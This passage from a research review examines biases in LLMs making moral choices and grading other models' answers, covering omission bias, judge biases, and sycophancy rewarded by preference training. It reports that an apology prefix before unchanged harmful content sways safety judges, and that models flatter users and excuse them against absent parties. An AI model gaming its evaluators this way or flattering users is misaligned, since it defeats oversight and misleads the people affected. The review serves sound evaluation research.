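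Sauter and Schirmer used difficult dilemmas from MoralChoice, as did Shaw and colleagues, and in both experiments grim text tended to push models toward breaking rules. Some of the shift that Sauter and Schirmer attribute to the victims' suffering may therefore come from the language itself. They acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes.

In a judge, the effect could help or hurt outsiders. A user who begins by describing a miserable week might make the judge harsher toward both warehouse answers, but their order would change only if the judge became harsher toward one than the other. The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that larger models may resist such distractions when they evaluate others, but one model is weak evidence.

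### A preference for doing nothing

People tend to judge harm caused by an action more severely than the same harm caused by a failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether models share it in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective-action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 set the benefits of an action against a moral rule.

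The models were more altruistic than people in the collective-action problems. In the other dilemmas, they favored inaction more strongly than people did. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), they did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so respect for rules cannot fully explain their stronger preference for inaction.

Altruism and inaction can be hard to tell apart. If someone hates a job that helps many people, staying is both the altruistic choice and the one that requires no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models were more altruistic than people only when helping required no action, choosing the altruistic option 99.25 percent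 of the time in those cases and about half the time otherwise.

A second study, with 474 people, reproduced the bias toward inaction and found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. If a roommate needs help while you are on an important call, a model biased toward inaction should answer "no" to leaving the call and "yes" to staying on it. A model biased toward "no" gives that answer to both questions and so contradicts itself. A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. In that study, 404 Media reports, the wording changed answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

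A preference for inaction is different from neglect of outsiders, and it can help or hurt them depending on the starting point. If the warehouse owner has no generators and asks whether to install them, a judge that favors inaction will protect the neighbors. If the generators are already running and the owner asks whether to replace them, the same judge will tend to favor keeping them, which leaves the neighbors exposed to the exhaust. A good test would include both cases, because a test with only new installations would make this judge look concerned about outsiders.

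### How large is the bias across models?

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias in eight models with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop this. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second. A model that answers "no" both times has favored inaction rather than applied a consistent view about whether the deer should be killed.

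The table shows how often each model chose inaction in both versions, chose action in both, or preferred the same outcome in both.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
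| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

The larger model in each of the three open families had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least, but it often made the opposite mistake of intervening in both versions, so a low rate of omission bias alone does not show that a model is consistent. None of the eight models is a current flagship, and the trend with size suggests that stronger models may do better.

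These rates overstate how common the bias is in ordinary dilemmas. The researchers had a language model answer each pair from five philosophical perspectives, including utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept only pairs where at least two perspectives consistently favored opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30 percent on the selected pairs and 17 percent on a random sample of all valid pairs. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether the models are more biased than people.

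A further problem is that "no" always means inaction in this test, so a model that merely prefers the word "no," a separate bias that Cheung and colleagues found, will appear to have omission bias. Gemma 3 12B answered "no" to about 77 percent of the questions. A model that answered "no" at that rate without reading the dilemmas would answer "no" to both versions about 59 percent of the time, close to Gemma's 55 percent. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, was clearly responding to the outcomes. It answered "no" to about 53 percent of the questions, which would produce two "no" answers 28 percent of the time by chance, but it gave two only 11 percent of the time.

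In Lee, Song and colleagues' experiment, models showed less omission bias on average when they reasoned before answering or first stated a relevant moral principle. They showed more when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it. The first two methods also made models somewhat more likely to intervene in both versions.

### Where these biases arise

Cheung and colleagues argue that the preferences for inaction and for "no" probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In a fourth study, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only pretraining, one was trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong biases.

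Centaur is a useful control because it shows that further training does not always produce these biases, so the content of the training seems to matter. The comparison with the pretrained version is weaker evidence, because a base model often fails to treat a prompt as a question to answer, and if its replies are close to random, it will show little bias of any kind. The study also covers only one family of models and cannot show which part of chatbot training is responsible.

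The result contrasts with Raiyan's donation experiment, where a Llama base model already gave more to an identified child. Both findings could be right, since a model could learn a preference for identified victims from human writing and a preference for inaction from people's ratings of its answers. If so, researchers could not infer the source of one bias from the source of another.

The psychologist Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's coauthors, told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases. In the roommate example, someone who reads only the advice not to leave the call, or only the advice not to stay on it, may find it sensible. They would need to read both to see the contradiction. An LLM judge that grades one conversation at a time would miss it too, so its labels could reward both pieces of advice.

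### Familiar dilemmas and reworded ones

A general objection to comparing models with people is that a model may match human answers because it was trained on similar dilemmas, without recognizing what makes an action right or wrong. Early successes often relied on well-known material. People more readily accept sacrificing one person to save several when they don't have to push the victim themselves. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced this framing effect on dilemmas from an earlier psychology study. In another study, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at .95.

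*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed a few words, sometimes only one letter, in 30 of those 464 scenarios to alter their meaning. If a model understands the scenarios as people do, its ratings should change as theirs do. The table shows four of the pairs, where a positive rating means the action was judged moral and a negative one means immoral.

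| Original scenario | Changed to | People's ratings | GPT-4o mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an elevator door before an elderly neighbor can get in | An elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | Before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
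| Copying a classmate's answers in a final exam | A classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

Across eight of the 30 pairs, including these four, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points and the model's by 0.5. The pair about debts is the most relevant to harm to third parties. In its new wording, children go without food, yet the model rated the action slightly higher than it did with the old wording.

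The objection has limits. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger models make fewer errors of a related kind, such as confusing words with their opposites. However, they report that Centaur also diverged from people on the reworded scenarios. Some of the new sentences are strange, and people disagreed widely about how to rate them. GPT-4o mini also did detect some changes in wording, and it responded more than people did to the difference between copying answers and copying notes.

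Even so, the objection affects how to read the other experiments. The two versions of the deer dilemma share most of their words but reverse what "no" means. A model that missed the reversal would give the same answer twice, and if that answer was "no," it would count as omission bias. Poor reading could therefore explain part of the higher rates in smaller models. Formatting can also change models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could be enough to do so, and they concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments did not hold up. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over several formats and both orders, which makes their results less vulnerable to this problem.

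The warehouse question is similarly hard for a judge. It closely resembles many harmless requests to cut an electricity bill, where the cheapest sound advice is usually the best answer. Only the words "diesel generators" show that this case is different. A researcher could test whether a judge's verdict depends on that difference by replacing the generators with an equally cheap but clean source of power and leaving every other word the same.

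## Experiments on models that grade other models' answers

Researchers already test LLM judges by changing one feature of a case and checking whether the verdict changes. They usually choose a feature that should not matter. A researcher takes two answers of known quality and records which one the judge prefers. The researcher then adds something irrelevant to one of them, such as an invented citation, and asks again. If the judge switches to the worse answer, the addition probably caused the switch.

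Some verdicts change by chance, so a careful test also sends the original prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these chance reversals and call the remainder the excess. If a judge reverses 12 of 100 verdicts after the citation appears and 4 of 100 when nothing has changed, the excess is 8 percentage points. They call a judge biased only if the 95 percent confidence interval for its excess is entirely above 5 percentage points.

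### What the catalogues of judge biases cover

CoBBLEr, a benchmark that Koo and colleagues published in 2024, tested six biases and found signs of bias in about 40 percent of comparisons. CALM, by Ye and colleagues, extended the list to twelve in 2025. Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's tests on two LLM judges from 2024, five from 2026 and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. For four of the tests, the table shows how many judges were biased in each.

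| Change to the prompt | Typed decision models (of 8) | 2026 LLM judges (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The answers swap places | 8 | 0 |
| A sentence claims that most people prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| The worse answer carries the name of a strong model | 3 | 0 |
| Redundant padding lengthens the better answer | 3 | 5 |

Position bias, the best-known bias in LLM judges, has almost disappeared from newer ones. When the order of the answers was swapped, the two 2024 judges had excesses of 37 and 21 points, while no 2026 judge exceeded 6. An emotional tone, or an invented citation added to the better answer, still swayed the 2026 judges.

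In these catalogues, "compassion fade" means that a judge behaves differently when answers carry the names of well-known models instead of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". This is unrelated to the decline in giving as the number of victims grows, which has the same name.

None of the nine tests changes who is harmed by an answer. The test whose name comes closest, diversity, changes the claimed identity of the assistant that wrote the answer. JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 12 biases that Zhou, Huang and colleagues present in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), doesn't vary who is harmed either. They define a judgment error as misestimating how well an answer does its task, and a bias as letting something irrelevant to the task change the verdict. By this definition, a judge that overlooks the warehouse's exhaust makes a judgment error, and one that changes its verdict because a patient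 has a name shows a bias.

That classification assumes the task includes avoiding harm to the neighbors. Zhou and colleagues hold that a verdict should depend only on how well each answer satisfies the user's instruction. If the instruction is to cut the electricity bill, a judge that marks down the generator answer because of the exhaust might count as biased. Standard prompts encourage the same reading. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces one in which the judge must choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt does not mention people outside the conversation.

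Scope neglect also needs a different kind of test, because the number of victims should change the verdict. CALM includes one test in which the verdict should change, called fallacy oversight. It corrupts the reasoning in the better answer, and the judge fails if it doesn't switch to the other one. A version for the warehouse could raise the number of hospital stays the exhaust causes from one a year, which costs less than the owner's extra saving, to 100. If the judge still chose the generators in 70 of 100 such cases, and reversed 4 of 100 verdicts by chance, its excess would be 66 points.

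### Emotional tone and vivid victims

Emotional tone biased the typed decision models most. For CALM, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing their content. When such a rewrite replaced the better answer, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent.

The answers in this test solve mathematics and science problems, so the result is not evidence about identifiable victims. One angry rewrite adds up the prices of two cars and includes the phrase "for crying out loud", but nobody in it suffers. Tone is how the writer sounds, whereas vividness is how much the reader learns about the person harmed. "Tragically, the exhaust will cause four hospital stays" is emotional without describing any of the patients, while "One of the four patients will be a retired bus driver with asthma" calmly describes a particular person.

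Emotional language and descriptions of individual victims often occur together in ordinary writing, so a test that varies both at once could mislead. Suppose a researcher adds a moving story about the bus driver to the battery answer, and the judge then prefers it less often. The judge may have disliked the tone while giving full weight to the harm. A clean test would use calm and emotional versions of the answer, each with and without a description of the victims.

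Some of the reversals behind the tone result may have been reasonable. Both answers to each question were correct, the better one was only clearer and more coherent, and anger or sadness can make an explanation less clear. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites changed almost every LLM judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which fits this possibility. They note that only human judgments of the same answers could show whether the reversals were reasonable.

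### Judges of safety

A judge told to assess safety has more reason to consider harm than one told to assess helpfulness. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently six judges consider harm when told to assess safety. GPT-4o mini answered 300 questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, in areas such as finance, credit and hiring, and 56 about violence, crime and other overt harm. Each judge then graded the answers yes or no on six criteria.

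The table shows the judges' agreement on the English answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
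| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges gave the same verdict on the safety of regulated advice 74 percent of the time, which is no more than chance would predict. Chance agreement was high because most of the judges rated nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the same answers unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice. Part of the disagreement is therefore about policy rather than how much harm an answer would do.

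GPT-4o mini mostly refused the questions about violence or gave standard disclaimers. Refusals are easy to recognize, so the better agreement on violence does not show that judges understand violence better. The study also had no human labels, so it measures consistency and cannot show which judge was right.

The warehouse case is closer to the first group of questions, because the advice is lawful and its harm is indirect. When someone asks a chatbot to assess a job applicant or a visa request, a mistake also affects someone outside the conversation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not separate these cases from advice that affects only the user.

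They also read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations by hand, in English and Hindi. This judge was better at recognizing appropriate content than at noticing what an answer had left out. It labeled one Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings and the English original safe, although the original lacked them too. This is a small sample from one judge, but a judge that overlooks omissions would also miss the exhaust when neither warehouse answer mentions it.

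The choice of judge can change an experiment's conclusion. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a study of agents that deal with another party on someone's behalf, two judges agreed perfectly on clear cases of harm, but their agreement on the borderline behavior of a small trained model was only 0.08 on a similar scale. Training reduced the rate of harm from 47.8 to 39.2 percent as judged by GPT-5 mini, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 percent as judged by a Claude Haiku model, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

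Judges also differ in how severely they score different harms. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a panel of several models scored medical answers. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored harm from bad information at 0.40 times the panel's average and economic harm at 1.49 times. A judge like that might penalize the diesel answer for its costs but overlook misleading advice that another judge would catch.

Rating scales can also hide differences in how many people are harmed. *StereoTales* (2026) compared how 23 models and people rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations, and the models used the top of the scale less often than people did. If a judge does the same when grading answers that could harm many people, it will have little room to distinguish 400 hospital stays from 4,000.

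Training judges to match people's ratings might not correct these problems, because people also weigh some harms more than others. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot. Requests involving immediate, tangible dangers, such as harm to children, tended to receive higher ratings, and features such as psychological and social harm predicted lower ratings. The participants rated requests rather than answers, but if people rate answers the same way, a judge trained to agree with them will learn to treat diffuse and indirect harm as minor.

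### Refusals that users dislike

A refusal on ethical grounds often denies the user something to protect someone else. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) used 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users see two models' answers to their question and choose the better one or declare a tie. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs. A classifier, trained on 3,500 hand-labeled answers and correct 88 percent of the time, separated ethical refusals from technical ones, such as a model explaining that it lacks current data.

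| Evaluator | Ethical refusals: won, lost, tied | Technical refusals: won, lost, tied |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8%, 51%, 41% | 16%, 46%, 39% |
| GPT-4o | 31%, 50%, 19% | 27%, 59%, 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27%, 58%, 15% | 24%, 66%, 9% |

Both LLM judges favored ethical refusals far more than users did, though these refusals still lost more often than they won. The jump from 8 to 31 percent overstates the difference, because the models rarely declared ties on any kind of answer. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won 14 percent of the time with users, 38 percent with GPT-4o and 32 percent with Llama. Technical refusals won 26, 31 and 27 percent of the time, respectively. Most of the disagreement between models and users therefore concerns refusals that cite an ethical reason.

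Pasch suggests that developers' safety training teaches models to value such refusals, and he takes no position on whether users or judges are right. Users are not impartial here, since they wanted the answer and are worse off without it. An LLM judge has no such stake, so its higher ratings could correct a bias in favor of the user. The ratings could also be too high, because some refusals protect nobody. The data do not record whom each refusal would have protected, and many refusals may concern harm to the user or just a controversial topic.

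### Apologies that change nothing

A judge could also reward a refusal for its wording, regardless of the harm it prevents. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this in *Safer or Luckier?* with 11 judges from 2024 or earlier and 576 prompts about dangers such as misinformation and self-harm. They added an opening sentence in which the chatbot apologized and claimed it could not respond, but left the rest of the answer unchanged. In one example, the apology is followed by ten tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory, as the user had requested.

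In the first test, each judge compared an answer with its apologetic copy and had to choose the safer one or declare a tie, which was always the correct verdict. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy 97 percentage points more often than the original, and GPT-4o chose it 83 points more often. Command R, a model from Cohere, chose the original 49 points more often, while the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected by the apology.

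The second test used answers from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's answers. That model's win rate rose by 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo judged and by 13 points when GPT-4o did. The effect was smaller than in the first test because the answers also differed in other ways. When two answers are almost identical, even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison. The second result is a better guide to comparisons between different chatbots, but the first may matter more in training, where one model often writes both answers.

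GPT-4o served as a judge in both studies, so its preference for apologies might explain why it rated refusals leniently in Chatbot Arena. This can't be the whole explanation, because technical refusals often begin with an apology too, and GPT-4o penalized those about as much as users did once Pasch controlled for factors such as length. The tasks also differed, since Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked GPT-4o to judge safety and Pasch asked it to judge overall quality.

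In the warehouse case, the risk is that a chatbot expresses regret to the neighbors and then recommends the generators anyway. If a judge preferred this answer to a plain recommendation of the generators, training on its verdicts would teach the chatbot to sound concerned without reducing the exhaust. Even a judge that usually agrees with people could have this preference, since Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more often with human raters were not necessarily harder to sway with irrelevant wording.

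### Judging without facts about the person affected

Even the safest wording cannot help a judge that lacks the facts it needs. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had three chatbots answer health and finance questions that anyone might ask, then had OpenAI's o3 score each answer's safety from 1 to 7. The judge gave some scores without any information about the user and others after receiving a profile, written by someone with professional experience, of a user with low, medium or high vulnerability.

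One question was how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot's advice to eat somewhat fewer calories may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Across all questions, the same answers scored about 5 without a user profile and about 3 with the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

Scores for low-vulnerability users were slightly higher when the judge had a profile than when it did not, so having a profile did not by itself make the judge mark answers down. But no human experts checked its ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added personal details to the user's question, using either details that users said they would disclose or details that professionals considered important. Neither set fully closed the gap.

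A judge that misses harm to the user, who wrote the question, is likely also to miss harm to people who took no part in the conversation. Giving the judge facts about the user will not reveal those people. Under the scoring guide in *Safe for Whom?* (2025), judges rate how likely "this user" is to suffer harm. The diesel answer could therefore earn an excellent safety score, because the warehouse owner would save money and might never breathe the exhaust.

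*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gives its judge a full description of the user's hidden situation before the judge scores harm. On a sample of answers, the judge's agreement with annotators from the users' regions was 0.81, after correcting for chance. A similar description of the neighbors, including how many live downwind, would give a judge most of the information it needs about the exhaust.

An uninformed judge can also make answers worse when a model revises them in response to the judge's complaints. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the share of answers that passed a check fell from 85.1 to 68.3 percent over three rounds of revision with an uninformed judge, but rose in every round with an informed one. The uninformed judge's complaints were evidently often wrong, and acting only on the most severe ones reduced the damage by about 60 percent.

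### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied who an answer harms and measured how LLM judges' verdicts change. Such an experiment would hold the answer's benefit and total harm constant and vary whether the harm falls on the user, a named outsider, a large group or a distant group.

The closest experiment tested chatbots answering requests rather than models grading answers. Han, Jeon and colleagues (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026) gave ten models first-person video, of the kind smart glasses might record, with a harmful spoken request. They varied whether the harm would fall on the user, a person visible in the video, someone absent or nobody in particular. The table shows the percentage of requests that received unsafe help in text from each of four models.

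| Model | User | Visible person | Absent person or group | No identifiable target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0 | 57.1 | 54.5 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 62.9 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 59.1 |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 74.7 | 77.6 |

Three of the four models gave unsafe help more often when the victim was unidentifiable than when the victim was visible, as an identifiable victim effect would predict. But the scenarios differed for each type of victim, and a request with no clear victim may also be less obviously harmful. Physical presence offered little extra protection, since three of the models were slightly more protective of absent people than of visible ones. Several models protected users less than outsiders, so the results also don't support the idea that models put the user first.

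Han and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each response was unsafe, and it agreed with human reviewers 93.8 percent of the time. That agreement measures how well it recognizes unsafe help with a harmful request, which is much easier than noticing that lawful advice about electricity will send neighbors to the hospital.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini rate scenarios of harm from AI. The model's ratings correlated with people's at .79 for severity and .71 for magnitude. But the study had tuned its procedure to match human ratings, so if people neglected some victims, a model that did the same would have seemed accurate. The human raters also agreed very little with one another (average reliability .07).

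Results on models as donors or decision-makers cannot establish whether models neglect these victims when they judge answers. The prompts in those experiments describe the victims and ask the model to decide about them, whereas a judge usually has to serve the user and may have to infer that anyone else is affected. An answer's clarity, length and accuracy also influence a judge's choice, so a preference large enough to change a donation might not change which answer the judge chooses.

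The same limits apply to studies of more realistic decisions. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models acting as managers chose between a harmful option that served their employer and a safer alternative. All of them avoided harm more as the percentage of people affected rose. But the percentage was given in the question, and the models were responsible for the decision, whereas a judge grades advice that someone else wrote and that another person may or may not follow.

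Concern that a model shows in one role can go unrewarded in another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, models wrote texts such as essays and grant abstracts, sometimes after being told that the work would lead to a harmful outcome. The models often complied but wrote worse texts, which won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with texts written for an ordinary competition. The quality comparison thus gave lower marks to the work in which the models, as writers, had responded to the harm.

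## Evidence from preference data, reward models and stages of training

A judge that overlooks the warehouse's neighbors may have learned to do so from the people whose labels trained it. That explanation assumes that human raters overlook the neighbors too, but nobody appears to have tested directly whether either raters or LLM judges do this. Preference datasets usually record which answer a person chose, but not who else the answer would have affected. The best available evidence concerns a narrower case, in which an answer takes the user's side against someone absent from the conversation.

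### What is known about human raters

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that egocentric bias, or judging things from one's own viewpoint, may lead raters to endorse answers that match their beliefs. Reward models would then learn to favor sycophantic answers. The paper presents this as a likely cause but does not measure it, and a rater who likes being agreed with does not necessarily ignore harm to strangers.

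Labels about harm also depend heavily on which raters supply them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled opinion and construct one from cues in the question. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so those raters leaned in a particular direction. If raters construct judgments this way, they are unlikely to penalize exhaust that neither warehouse answer mentions.

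The closest human experiment concerns interpersonal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic advice rated its quality 0.38 points higher than other participants rated theirs, and said they were more likely to return for more, by 0.51 points. But they were also 1.08 points more convinced that they were in the right, and 0.53 points less willing to repair the conflict with the other person.

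These participants had a stake in the conflict, which a hired rater usually lacks. The advice may also have convinced them that they owed the other person nothing, so their ratings don't show that they noticed the harm to that person and discounted it.

### Both sides of a quarrel

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how far chatbots go to protect a user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to hang bags of trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply says yes, because visitors should take their trash home and bins can attract vermin. GPT-4o replies that the user was not at fault and commends the intention to clean up.

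Eight models answered 3,027 open-ended requests for advice that people had also answered. GPT-4o labeled each answer for four behaviors, such as comforting the user without criticism. For a fifth behavior, endorsing a user who was in the wrong, the researchers used 4,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment had found the author at fault in half of these posts. The table also shows which behaviors were more common in preferred answers in the existing preference data that Cheng and colleagues analyzed.

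| Behavior | Models | People | More common in preferred answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting without criticism | 76% | 22% | Yes |
| Hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% | Yes |
| Suggesting only ways to cope, not to change the situation | 53% | 17% | No difference found |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% | No difference found |
| Endorsing an author whom the top comment blamed | 42% | Not applicable | Not tested |

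A low rate of endorsement does not always mean better judgment. When the models had to give a one-word verdict, Gemini 1.5 Flash excused only 18 percent of the posters whom the top comment had judged at fault, but it also blamed 47 percent of those whom the top comment had cleared. GPT-4o excused 52 percent of the first group and blamed only 5 percent of the second. Gemini therefore blamed posters more often whether or not the top comment had. The top comments are an imperfect standard because they reflect the views of one online community.

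A later version of ELEPHANT is less affected by how harshly a model usually judges. It takes a dispute in which Reddit users cleared the poster and retells it from the other party's side. The model judges each version separately. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), which compares chatbots' user interfaces with their APIs, counts a pair as morally sycophantic if the model answers "not at fault" both times. Scoring a pair requires only the two verdicts, so it needs no LLM judge.

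Even this test cannot distinguish a model that favors whoever is asking from one that excuses everybody. A third version, told by an outside observer, would help. If a model blames the wrongdoer in that version but excuses the same person when they are the user, it is favoring the user.

### What preference labels reward

Cheng and colleagues found 1,404 personal advice queries in three preference datasets: 946 in PRISM, 359 in LMSys and 99 in UltraFeedback. The preferred answers were significantly more comforting and indirect than the rejected ones, but did not differ detectably in the action they suggested or in how often they accepted the user's framing. These results suggest that the labels reward a soothing manner more clearly than they reward bad advice. The researchers did not test whether raters in these datasets also favored answers that excused users at fault. UltraFeedback's labels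 came from a language model, so those 99 queries are not evidence about human raters.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), looked for the missing distinction between appropriate and inappropriate agreement. An LLM judge identified each claim a user made, rated how well supported it was, and scored each answer's agreement from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). On 299 test cases, the judge matched the majority of three human annotators 92 percent of the time. The researchers then applied it to three sets of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compare four answers.

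The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last row counts only agreement that the judge considered inappropriate.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
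| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| All, counting only inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate, which challenges the common view that people simply reward flattery. But their conclusion fits Chatbot Arena poorly. The largest margin they list for that dataset, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which are the claims most likely to affect an absent person. This margin does not show that voters wanted the model to endorse the claim, because a more agreeable answer might have disagreed with the user more gently.

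Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people give more sycophantic labels when they judge answers to their own questions. If so, the margin in Chatbot Arena should be large. But the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of having a personal stake.

Training can amplify a small preference in the labels. Among pairs that differed in agreeability, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment. Suppose a chatbot originally writes both answers equally often. Under the idealized formula for reinforcement learning, with a penalty strength of 0.1, a 59 percent preference would make it write the agreeable one 97 percent of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways, so measuring how much of this amplification occurs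 would require actually training a model.

### When sycophancy appears during training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three open model families. Each family starts with a base model. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training then teaches it to favor chosen answers over rejected ones. Some models receive further training afterwards.

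The researchers used three benchmarks, which measure whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, repeats a user's opinions or protects a user's face. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the fine-tuned version's sycophancy score was at least 92 percent of the preference-trained version's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

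The table shows the scores most relevant to absent people. The average combines four ELEPHANT measures of comforting, indirectness and accepting the user's framing. "Excused both sides" is the percentage of 1,591 disputes in which the model cleared both parties.

| Model and measure | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, ELEPHANT average | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
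| SmolLM3 3B, excused both sides | 0.1 | 71.0 | 47.0 | 60.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, ELEPHANT average | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B, excused both sides | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, ELEPHANT average | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, excused both sides | 76.3 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 |

The base models' verdicts on disputes are not meaningful, because each model gave nearly the same answer whatever the post described. The later stages are more informative. Most of the rise in the ELEPHANT average came before preference training, which is the strongest evidence against treating preference labels as the main cause of sycophancy.

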